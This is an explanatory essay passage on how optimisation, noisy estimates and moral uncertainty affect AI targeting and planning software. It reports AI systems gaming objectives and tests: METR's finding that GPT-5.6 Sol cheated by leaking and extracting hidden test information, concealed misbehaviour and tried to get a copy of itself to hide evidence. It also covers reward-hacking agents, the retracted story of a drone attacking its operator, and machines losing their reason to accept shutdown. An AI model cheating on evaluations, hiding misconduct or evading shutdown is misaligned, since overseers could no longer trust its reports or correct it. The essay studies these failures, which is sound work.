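*M* − *λE*

where *M* is military advantage and *λ* is the weight on civilian harm, as in the previous section. *E* replaces *D* and is only the software's estimate of civilian deaths, covering only those that the designers told it to count. Suppose they included deaths from the blast and nothing else, because those are the easiest to calculate. The score is then a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system pursues in place of what its designers care about.

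### Harm that nobody counts

Suppose the ammunition truck is again parked beside the substation. The software can generate two plans: wait until the truck leaves, or attack it at once. A more thorough search finds a third, breaking the road at night where it crosses the town's water main so that a whole convoy gets stuck. The figures are invented, and *λ* is 1.

| Plan | Military advantage | Deaths from the blast | Later deaths from lost power or water | Score counting the blast only | Score counting all deaths |
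| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait until the truck leaves | 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Attack the truck at once | 5 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Break the road and the water main | 6 | 0.1 | 8 | 5.9 | −2.1 |

A weak planner that finds only the option of waiting scores 3.7 however the deaths are counted. A planner that finds all three options chooses to break the water main, which raises the score to 5.9 but lowers the result the commander cares about to −2.1. Expected deaths from the blast also fall, from 0.3 to 0.1, so an army that judged the software by blast deaths alone would think it had become more humane.

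Caring more about civilians can make this worse. If the commander raises *λ* to 10, waiting scores 1, attacking at once scores 0, and breaking the water main, the worst plan, scores 5. Its lead over waiting grows from 2.2 to 4 because the extra weight applies only to the deaths that the software counts.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, people care about several features of the world, such as military success, safety from explosions and clean water, and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so giving up some of one feature makes room for more of another. The machine's objective rewards only some of these features. The machine keeps changing the world until its score reaches the maximum, or increases the score without limit if there is no maximum.

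Their theorem says that full optimisation of any such incomplete objective will eventually push the true value of the outcome down to any level you care to name, or lower, under two conditions:

- For every level of value, the set of outcomes that are both possible and at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level.
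- At least one feature missing from the objective can fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for example, if the features contribute separately to value and to resource use, each extra unit of a feature uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as people get more of that feature. The theorem applies whatever method the machine uses to optimise.

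The paper describes where unlimited optimisation ends up, but not how soon the damage starts. In its example of a system that recommends videos, the true value rises at first, then levels off and falls. A town's water supply also cannot fall below zero, which limits the harm. The model assumes that the machine can always trade an omitted feature for something it is rewarded for. But the planner would gain nothing by wrecking a distant orchard, so the danger is greatest for things it can damage to raise its score, like the water main under the road.

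Designers can't list everything the objective should cover. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares writing an objective for a machine to writing a contract, whose drafters also struggle to express their intentions in terms that will guide someone else's behaviour. A soldier ordered to stop a convoy usually knows without a written clause that he should not cut off a town's water to do it, but the toy objective includes no such background knowledge.

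One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is for the machine to leave unchanged every feature its objective does not mention. Each gain in its score can then be a true gain. This is difficult because nobody has a complete list of those features, and a strike always changes something. But an army could apply part of the idea by ruling out any plan that affects water, power or hospitals, even if the software cannot estimate the resulting deaths.

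The other remedy is for people to revise the objective regularly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can guarantee improvement if the objective always covers the features that matter most at that moment, the machine doesn't waste features the objective omits, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the machine might waste those features, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

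The requirement about speed is hard to meet in war. At the pace of the first day of the war with Iran, a planner might finish its target list before a hospital's generators ran out of fuel.

### Can a planner be too capable?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a highly capable machine with a fixed objective based only on outcomes will tend to produce a catastrophe. They compare the machine's results with those of an agent that knows nothing about the world or what people want. A robot running an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly safe. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal could rearrange everything. They define a catastrophe as an outcome worse than a threshold set between these two results.

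Under their conditions, the designer could avoid catastrophe by writing a better objective, but this would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the machine's capability by the right amount also avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results. The table gives a small example of how limits can help. A planner that could consider only waiting or attacking at once would do less harm than one that also considered the water main, although one that could consider only waiting would do better still.

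The result concerns machines far more capable than any current military planner, and the paper's model assumes the machine has full knowledge of its environment. The result also applies only to objectives that score outcomes. A flat ban on attacking water supplies applies to the action itself, as does part of the function that Aliman and Kester proposed. Such a ban would rule out the worst plan whatever its score, but it would protect only what its drafters thought to include.

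### Choosing among noisy estimates

Suppose the designers now include every kind of death, and the software's estimates are right on average. When the software searches through many plans, it can still overrate the one it picks, because each estimate contains some random error and the plan that looks best has probably benefited from an error in its favour. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it is general.

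The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher. So the chosen plan's estimate must exceed its true value by at least as much as the best plan's estimate exceeds the best plan's true value. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best plan's excess is zero on average. The chosen plan therefore turns out, on average, no better than its estimate, and usually worse.

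The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when all *n* plans are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation *σ*. The best-looking plan is then overrated on average by *σ* times

*n* ∫ *z* *φ*(*z*) *Φ*(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*z*

where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and *Φ* is the share of the curve below *z*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, derives this formula and reproduces Smith and Winkler's table, which gives 1.54*σ* for 10 plans. The formula gives 2.51*σ* for 100 plans and 3.24*σ* for 1,000.

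If the plans really are equally good, this does no harm by itself, because the commander would get the same result from any of them. It becomes harmful when a plan can go ahead only if its estimated harm is below a limit. Arkin's ethical governor combines a search with such a limit.

Suppose every available plan would kill eight civilians, the limit is five, and the estimates have a standard deviation of two deaths.

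| Plans the software examines | Lowest estimate, on average | Chance that at least one plan passes | Civilians the chosen plan would kill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.0 | 7% | 8 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 50% | 8 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 99.9% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | Almost 100% | 8 |

The limit stops the attack 93% of the time when the planner considers one plan, but almost never when it considers 100. The attack is no better and the limit is the same, but the faster planner has had more chances to draw an estimate that is too low. An officer reading its report would see an expected three deaths and might reasonably approve.

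The effect is smaller when some plans are much better than others, because the search has real differences to find. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced the originally published figures, which understated the effect in that case. The effect is also smaller when the estimates share the same error. If every plan relies on one outdated population map, no plan benefits from a more favourable map than another. But if the map leaves out half the town, all the estimates will be too low, and the limit will fail for a different reason.

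Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with a prior, meaning what the army would have expected before making the estimate. They call this "disciplined skepticism". If true harm varies between plans with a standard deviation of *τ* around an average of *m*, and both the harm and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

*m* + (*E* − *m*) × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

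If similar plans kill eight people on average and *τ* is 1, the fraction is 1/5, so an estimate of three deaths is corrected to seven and the plan fails the limit. No estimate above zero would pass, so searching through more plans cannot help until the software gets better information. If *τ* is 4 instead, the fraction is 4/5 and the corrected estimate is four deaths. The plan rightly passes, because a low estimate is much more likely to reflect a real difference.

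The correction needs reliable values for *m* and *τ*. Ben-Haim asks where such probabilities would come from, and readers commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about the paper, raise the same problem. An army would probably use its records of earlier strikes. If those records missed half the deaths, it would set *m* at four instead of eight, and the plan with an estimate of three would be corrected to 3.8 and pass again.

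The estimates themselves can provide part of the answer. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of true values from the whole set of options. If the software's errors are known to have a standard deviation of two, and its estimates for 100 plans have about the same standard deviation, it can infer that the differences between the estimates are mostly noise. However, this method won't reveal an error that affects every plan equally.

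A simpler check is to estimate the chosen plan's death toll again using separate data. The search did not use this new estimate to choose the plan, so in the example it would average eight deaths and pass only 7% of the time. If the plan fails, the army must not then try the next one on the list, because a planner that keeps submitting plans until one passes both checks has a 36% chance of success with 100 plans and a 99% chance with 1,000.

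### Higher scores and worse results

Random error makes the option chosen by a search tend to fall short of its score, but if the errors behave like those in the example, a higher score should still mean a better result on average. In experiments with software agents, however, the score has risen while the real result got worse. This is usually called over-optimisation, which means pursuing a proxy objective past the point where improving it also advances the real goal.

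Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed objectives in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing the video game *Riverraid*. They trained agents of different sizes on each flawed objective, then measured how well the agents met the intended one. In five of the nine cases, agents did worse on the intended objective as they became more capable. In four of those five, performance dropped suddenly once the agents passed a certain size.

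One of the tasks was to help cars merge onto a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there. The many cars already on the motorway kept moving quickly, so the average speed went up.

A sudden change like this is a problem for weapons testing. Someone who had tested only the smaller agents would have seen sensible merging every time, and a trend line through those results would not have predicted the parked cars. The researchers also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their behaviour with a trusted agent's. Each detector they tested scored below 60% on at least one task, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

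Better information didn't fix a bad objective either. In the pandemic task, the agent's objective ignored the political cost of restrictions. When more testing gave the agent more accurate data, its real performance became slightly worse. The effect was small, but it gives some reason to doubt that better sensors will make a military planner more humane. A planner whose objective leaves out the water supply may just use more detailed data about the road to find the water main.

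Capability did help in one case. In *Riverraid*, the researchers rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, then measured the ordinary game score. Larger agents flew better, shot less and survived longer, and they earned more points because the game also rewards progress. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. Otherwise, doing better on the flawed objective also meant doing better on the real one, so more capable agents did better on both.

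Most of the proxy objectives that failed were positively correlated with the real objective, even for agents that exploited the difference between them. An army could therefore check thousands of ordinary plans, find that low-scoring ones usually harm more civilians, and still have an objective that fails when a planner searches hard for the highest score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise a learned objective before the results get worse. They worked with language models, whose developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Because collecting human opinions is expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised answers against the smaller ones, and then scored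 the results with the large one.

In one method, the software writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score from the small reward model. The large model's score followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original ones. For this method, *d* is the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constant *α* describes the early gains, and *β* describes how quickly they turn into losses. The true score peaks when *d* reaches *α*/2*β*.

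With invented values of 1 for *α* and 0.25 for *β*, the true score is 0.83 when the software picks the best of 10 answers and about 1.00 when it picks the best of 100. It then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000, the most the researchers tested with this method. As the true score falls, the score the software uses to pick answers keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues show why random error alone cannot explain the decline. If the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the quality of the answers, the shrinkage formula applies, and the true score must keep rising with the measured one, only more slowly. They think the decline comes mostly from the search reaching answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the answers have become too long.

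A model that estimates civilian harm could fail in the same way. It would learn from past strikes, most of which followed familiar patterns. A planner that searched for the lowest estimated harm would tend to choose unusual plans that the model wrongly rates as safe, and the army has the least evidence about those plans.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a more capable agent behaves worse. Pan and colleagues found that it often did. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, but they tested only two sizes and warned that models able to manipulate the measure deliberately might not follow the same pattern. Over-optimisation clearly fell when the reward model, which judges the agent's output, was larger or trained on more data. So an army with limited money might protect more civilians by improving its estimates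 of harm than by buying a faster planner.

Later work found the same rise and fall in systems that learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse, which suggests that the search can still exploit other flaws after a known one is removed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) says that earlier research often took the proxy as given, without examining how much optimisation a particular set of human judgements can support. For a military planner, that limit would be the number of plans it can safely search with the data it has.

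### Cheating on the test

An AI model can also raise its score by tampering with the test. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it hid code in its practice submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

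The measured ability depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest and amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR does not consider any of the three figures a reliable measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

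These were programming tasks, and the results don't show how the model would behave in a military system. But an army that buys a planner will also rely on tests to find out how many civilians it endangers. If the planner can improve its score by reading the answer key, a low figure for civilian harm may reflect cheating rather than safer plans. Some scoring rules, such as the one in the REBAR drone tests, can reward failure even without cheating.

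### The drone that attacked its operator

The most famous military example of a machine gaming its objective did not happen. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain in 2023, Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what sounded like a simulation. In his account, according to PolitiFact, an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a person gave the final order to attack. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred result, so when the operator said no, it attacked the operator. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

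The story spread widely online. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that on 2 June the society added a notice to its website saying Hamilton had misspoken. The simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton said in a statement quoted by Vice, though he added that the outcome was plausible.

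The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves, but it does illustrate how an objective can leave out something important. The imaginary drone is rewarded for destroying missile sites, and its objective omits the operator. When the designers add the operator, they still omit the tower, so the drone attacks that instead. They could do better by rewarding only attacks the operator has approved. Destroying the tower would then gain the drone nothing, because silence would no longer count as permission. But the drone would need approval to earn a reward, and it might get more approvals by showing the operator only the evidence that favoured a strike.

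### Would a better model know what people meant?

Defenders of capable machines can reply that these failures come from taking an objective too literally. People who ask for a convoy to be stopped obviously don't want a town to lose its water. A model may well have learned this from the vast amount of human writing it was trained on, and a more capable model should be better at inferring what its instructions leave out.

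This is a good reply to the problem of omission, and the model's estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose it assigns a probability *p* to the commander caring about deaths from lost water as much as deaths from the blast. Breaking the water main then has an expected score of 5.9 − 8*p*, while waiting still scores 3.7, so waiting is better whenever *p* is above 27.5%. A model that was merely unsure what the commander wanted would avoid the worst plan and would also have a reason to ask him.

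Understanding what the commander wants helps less with noisy estimates. A planner can know that the commander wants few deaths and still choose a plan because its estimated death toll is too low by chance. A capable model might know about this effect, called the optimizer's curse, and correct for it, but it would still need trustworthy records to set the prior.

The reply is least convincing for gaming, because a model can know what people want and still pursue the score. METR believes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating may have come from unclear instructions. But METR also says the model concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. Misunderstanding what people wanted does not easily explain this concealment.

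So the reply holds when the system's choices depend on its best understanding of what people want, rather than on the score its training rewarded. That understanding must also stay accurate for the strange plans that a powerful search finds. Larger reward models helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but the true score still fell eventually. Marklund and colleagues say their result covers objectives learned from human choices as well as those written by hand, so learning from people does not by itself avoid the problem.

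The reply also depends on the commander caring whether the town has water. If he doesn't, a model that understands him perfectly will still break the water main.

An army could test whether a system follows the intention behind its score or only the score itself by giving it practice problems in which the highest-scoring plan does obvious harm that the score leaves out. Choosing a lower-scoring plan that avoids the harm would be some evidence that the system follows the intention. But METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, and a model that recognises a practice problem might reject the harmful plan there and still choose it in a real war.

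## How should a machine act when it is unsure of the facts or of what is right?

A drone is circling a town as a bus full of evacuees leaves. A man is standing on a rooftop beside the road with something long on his shoulder. He may be a fighter about to fire a rocket at the bus, or a resident fixing an aerial. The curtains are drawn in the room below him, and a family of four may be inside. A strike would kill the man and anyone in the room. If he is a fighter and nobody stops him, his rocket will kill three passengers.

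The drone's software can be unsure about both the facts and the morality of this. If the army has good records of similar scenes, the software may have reliable odds, say a 90% chance that the man is a fighter and, independently, a 20% chance that the family is at home. In an unfamiliar town it may have no sound basis for either figure. Even with all the facts, it could face moral uncertainty, or doubt about which moral view is right. It could have confirmed that the family is at home and still be unsure whether it may kill four people to save three, or five, or fifty.

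### Three rules applied to the rooftop

With known odds, there are four possible situations. The table counts only civilian deaths.

| The man | The family | Chance | Deaths if the drone strikes | Deaths if it holds back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighter | Away | 72% | 0 | 3 |
| Fighter | At home | 18% | 4 | 3 |
| Resident | Away | 8% | 1 | 0 |
| Resident | At home | 2% | 5 | 0 |

An expected-value rule averages over the rows. Striking leads to 0.9 expected deaths and holding back leads to 2.7, so the rule selects a strike. It selects a strike whenever the chance that the man is a fighter exceeds the chance that the family is at home by more than 25 percentage points.

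Worst-case caution compares only the worst result of each option. At worst, striking leads to five deaths and holding back leads to three, so the drone holds back. But if the rocket could kill six passengers, the same rule would favour a strike, even if there were only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the man was a fighter. Because the rule ignores probabilities, it always avoids the option with the larger possible disaster, and that disaster may be the one the enemy could cause.

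Another approach is a fixed prohibition, such as the requirement under the rule of distinction that an attacker treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian. If a 10% chance that the man is a resident counts as doubt, the drone holds back however many people are on the bus. If a clearer picture then shows a rocket launcher, the prohibition no longer protects him. It never covered the family. Whether their expected deaths are excessive is a question of proportionality, which requires someone to weigh those deaths against the expected military advantage.

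### When nobody knows the odds

In the unfamiliar town, the software might only be able to estimate the chance of a fighter at between 50% and 95% and the chance of a family at between 10% and 70%. The expected-value rule then gives no single answer. The midpoints favour a strike by 0.3 lives, but the evidence doesn't support them over any other points in the ranges.

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each option more cautiously, by the least favourable odds in the range. For striking, these are a 50% chance of a fighter and a 70% chance of a family, which give 3.3 expected deaths. For holding back, they are a 95% chance of a fighter, which gives 2.85, so the drone holds back. If the top of the range for the family were 55% instead of 70%, striking would give 2.7 and the drone would attack. Whoever sets the ranges therefore has a lot of influence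 over the result.

More capable software could narrow the ranges or detect that it is in unfamiliar conditions. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) notes that detecting anomalies can trigger a fail-safe when a model meets an unfamiliar and highly uncertain situation. A factory robot can usually just stop, but a drone that stops leaves the bus exposed, so its designers have to decide which failure counts as safe.

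### Eckersley's argument against strict objectives

A system that scores every outcome on one scale cannot represent moral doubt, because for any two outcomes it ranks one higher or treats them as equal. Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that no system making high-stakes decisions about human lives should work this way. One of his examples is autonomous weapons, which may have to trade off the lives of fighters on both sides, civilians, and people who have surrendered.

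His argument relies on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. A theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius shows that four plausible conditions conflict:

- **Quality:** some equal population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off and adding more people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
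- **Inequality aversion:** if a small group is very well off and a large enough group is badly off, it would be at least as good for everyone to share one level just above that of the badly off.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** of two populations of the same size, an equal one is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.

For an example of the conflict, suppose each life has a score, with 100 for an excellent life and 1 to 3 for lives barely worth living, and suppose 1,000 people at 100 satisfy the quality condition. Raising them to 101 and adding a million people at 1 makes the population no worse, by dominance addition. Putting everyone at 2 is then at least as good, by inequality aversion, if a million is a large enough group. Putting everyone at 3 instead is better still, by egalitarian dominance. This makes about a million people at 3 better than the original 1,000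 at 100, which the quality condition rules out, so no consistent ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

Eckersley concludes that the system should leave some of these comparisons undecided. It must leave at least two undecided, because any three together would settle the fourth.

He also proves a version with probabilities. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the chances of breaking each one must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of those chances must be 25% or more. For a circle of *n* conditions, at least one chance must be 1/*n* or more.

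Under one rule he suggests, a system takes the action most likely to be best only if that action's probability exceeds the next one's by a set margin. Otherwise, it asks a person. If the drone's software gave a 70% chance that striking was better and a 30% chance that holding back was, the difference would be 40 percentage points. If the required margin were 50 points, the software would ask a person.

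The best reply is that a weapon does not face the choice in the theorem. An objective that misjudges a case involving a million barely happy people might still rank the options on the rooftop sensibly. Eckersley answers that the same tensions already affect small decisions by bureaucracies and decision-support software, and that similar conflicts are likely wherever goals such as freedom, fairness and wellbeing compete. That is plausible, but none of his theorems covers the choices a weapon makes. Some philosophers would give up the quality condition, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into a machine while people disagree so much.

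Eckersley's argument is therefore stronger for software that allocates scarce medicine across a country than for a single strike. A machine that hasn't decided which option is better still does something, even if it only keeps circling. He lists several ways to act in that case, including doing nothing, asking, searching for a better option and choosing at random, and admits that none is ideal.

### Weighing several moral views

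Two moral views judge the rooftop strike differently. On the first, only the number of civilian deaths matters, so striking is better by 1.8 lives. On the second, killing innocent people is wrong in a way that failing to save them is not, so only the 0.9 deaths the drone would be expected to cause count. Suppose the designers' credence, or degree of belief, is 60% in the first view and 40% in the second.

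The simplest approach is to follow the most credible view, which here means striking. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result then depends on how people divide up the views. If the designers separated the death-counting view into two slightly different versions, each with a credence of 30%, the view against killing would become the most credible and the drone would not strike, even though nothing about the rooftop had changed.

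They argue instead for maximising expected choiceworthiness, at least when one can compare the views on a common scale. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours an option. The rule multiplies each view's score for an option by the credence in that view, then adds up the results. If *k* is how bad one killing is on the second view, measured in deaths on the first, striking scores

0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 0.9*k* = 1.08 − 0.36*k*

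compared with zero for holding back. The drone strikes if *k* is below 3.

One argument is that people may not know what kind of doubt they have. In one example, Sophie is sure that she should not eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether a chicken is one. Her doubt might be about what chickens can experience or about which experiences matter. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat. Hedging can also be sensible, because an option that is slightly wrong on every view may be better than one that is fine on one view and terrible on another.

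The weak point is *k*, because there is no accepted way to measure it and the decision in this case depends on it. An extreme value of *k* can also let a barely credible view determine the decision, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. If the view against killing treated each killing as a million times worse than a death, a credence of just over two in a million in that view would be enough to stop the strike. An equally extreme view that no enemy may ever escape could just as easily force a strike.

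### A parliament of moral views

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes a method that does not need *k*. Each moral view has delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence, here 60 and 40. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the false belief gives the majority a reason to compromise.

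A third option is for the drone to use its time to warn the bus driver instead of striking. He may not hear in time, so 1.2 passengers would die on average. The 60 delegates who count deaths would prefer a strike, which averages 0.9 deaths. But if they insist on it, they expect a lottery with a 60% chance of a strike and a 40% chance of holding back, which averages 1.62 deaths, so the warning is better for them. The other 40 delegates support the warning because the drone kills nobody. Both groups therefore vote for it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would also lead to the warning for any *k* above 0.5, but the parliament reaches it without comparing the two views.

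Someone had to think of warning the driver, though, and the method has no rule for who proposes the options. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. With three equally credible views and three options, two-thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A, so the order of the votes determines the outcome. Newberry and Ord note that deciding everything in a single negotiation would avoid this, but nobody could work out what such a parliament would decide.

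Other methods suit a strike less well or depend on a choice made in advance. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss splitting resources between moral views in proportion to credence, which makes sense for charitable donations, but a strike cannot be divided that way. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks the views in order of priority. If the view against killing comes first, holding back and warning the driver tie, and the drone warns the driver because that leads to fewer deaths. If minimising deaths comes first, the drone strikes.

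### What happened when agents learned to vote

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built similar ideas into software agents that learn by trial and error. They tested the agents in simple grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else.

Their first method, Nash voting, gives an agent for each moral view a budget of votes, which the agent learns to use strategically. When there was only one decision, each agent used all its votes, so the view with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. In the rooftop case, the drone would strike whether the rocket threatened three passengers or thirty, and it would never compromise by choosing the warning. When the agents expected a second decision with unknown stakes, they saved some votes,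 and their voting depended more on how many people were at risk.

The second method, variance voting, rescales the scores so that each view's scores have the same average spread, then weights them by the confidence placed in each view. Its choices changed with the stakes and included compromises between the views. But adding an option that neither view would choose could change the result.

We can see why from the researchers' own scores. Suppose a single decision has five people on the track and one on the side track, with 60% credence in the death-counting view. That view scores diverting the trolley at −1 and doing nothing at −5, while the view against causing harm scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at 0. After rescaling, each view's preference has the same strength, so diverting wins by 60 to 40. If a "doomsday" button is added, which the two views score at −300 and −10, the death-counting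 view's scores vary so much that rescaling almost removes the difference between one death and five, and doing nothing wins by about five to one.

For an armed drone, the equivalent of the doomsday button could be a bomb large enough to destroy the street. Both views would reject using it on the rooftop, but loading it onto the drone could change whether the drone fired a smaller bomb. Designers could remove such an option if they noticed it, though Ecoffet and Lehman say how to do this is not obvious in more complicated cases.

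### When doubt about facts affects the moral weights

The methods so far keep the credence in each moral view fixed. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a machine should lower its credence in a view that it cannot reliably apply. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin. With little time or computing power, the robot predicts that the blockade will last, in which case the insulin would save more lives. A fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade would probably end soon. They would therefore give the death-counting view less weight when judging whether to save the insulin, but not when judging whether to save the patient, where the result is clear.

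They prove that the machine can choose an option that every moral view ranks lower, because the weights differ between options. Suppose one view scores option A at 10 and option B at 9, and another scores them at 2 and 1, so both prefer A. If doubt cuts the first view's weight to 10% for A but leaves it at 50% for B, and the second view gets the remaining weight, A totals 2.8 and B totals 5, so the machine picks B.

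Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend present in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they do not think it shows the method is wrong. But it would be simpler to adjust the forecast for the doubt and leave the moral weights unchanged. If the robot's forecast was 90% and should have been 60%, lowering it corrects the error directly. Changing the moral weight makes more sense when nobody knows how reliable the forecast is.

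No rule for handling moral uncertainty is generally accepted, so some developers let the model choose. *MET* (2026), a method for moral reasoning in language models, includes a prompt that lists five approaches, such as expected value and avoiding the worst outcome, and has the model choose from them. In the rooftop case, that choice could determine whether the drone fires.

### Machines that doubt their own objective

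A machine can also be unsure whether its objective captures what its designers wanted. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and four co-authors proposed inverse reward design, in which the machine treats the written objective as evidence about the real one. For each possible real objective, it estimates how likely the designers would have been to write the objective they did, given the settings they had in mind.

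In one test, the designers' objective covered grass and dirt, but the simulated robot then came across lava. An ordinary agent would treat lava as safe to cross because the objective set no penalty for it. With inverse reward design, the agent inferred that the objective was no guide to lava, since its designers would have written the same objective whether or not they cared about lava. When it also planned cautiously, it tended to go round. A military planner that reasoned this way might avoid the water main its objective left out. But it would have to recognise the main as something new, and war involves so many unfamiliar things that the planner might rarely act.

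A machine that is unsure of its objective can also have a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants the best result for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose a strike is worth +2 if it is right and −8 if it is wrong.

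| The machine's choice | Value if the strike is right | Value if it is wrong | Expected value at 90% confidence | Expected value at 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strike at once | 2 | −8 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask someone who is always right | 2 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| Ask someone who is wrong 5% of the time | 1.9 | −0.4 | 1.67 | 1.88 |

If the person is always right, asking is never worse than the other choices, and it is better when the machine thinks the strike could be either right or wrong. The machine learns from a refusal that the strike would have been wrong. But the advantage of asking over striking at once falls from 0.80 to 0.08 as the machine's confidence that the strike is right rises from 90% to 99%. If the person makes mistakes 5% of the time, the machine does better by striking without asking once its confidence passes about 98.7%.

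Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The advantage of asking is

*σ*²*S* − |*μ*|*C*

where *S* is how quickly the person's chance of approving rises with the action's real value, and *C* is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. More doubt raises *σ* and strengthens the reason to ask. As *σ* shrinks, the first term fades, and what remains is the cost of the person's mistakes.

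This means more information can remove the safeguard, which is not a problem if the machine is right to be confident. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. If the machine's 99% confidence is accurate, striking without asking is slightly better than consulting the fallible person, by 0.02.

A wrong model is a serious problem. Suppose the machine reports 99% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. Striking at once then has a true expected value of zero, while asking the same fallible person has an expected value of 1.44. The machine strikes anyway, because it calculates that striking is better by 0.02. A second camera with the same blind spot as the first could cause this overconfidence.

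Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, but they leave the problem of incorrect models to later work. In 2018, Ryan Carey gave examples in which an error in a machine's model of people's goals removed its reason to obey a shutdown order.

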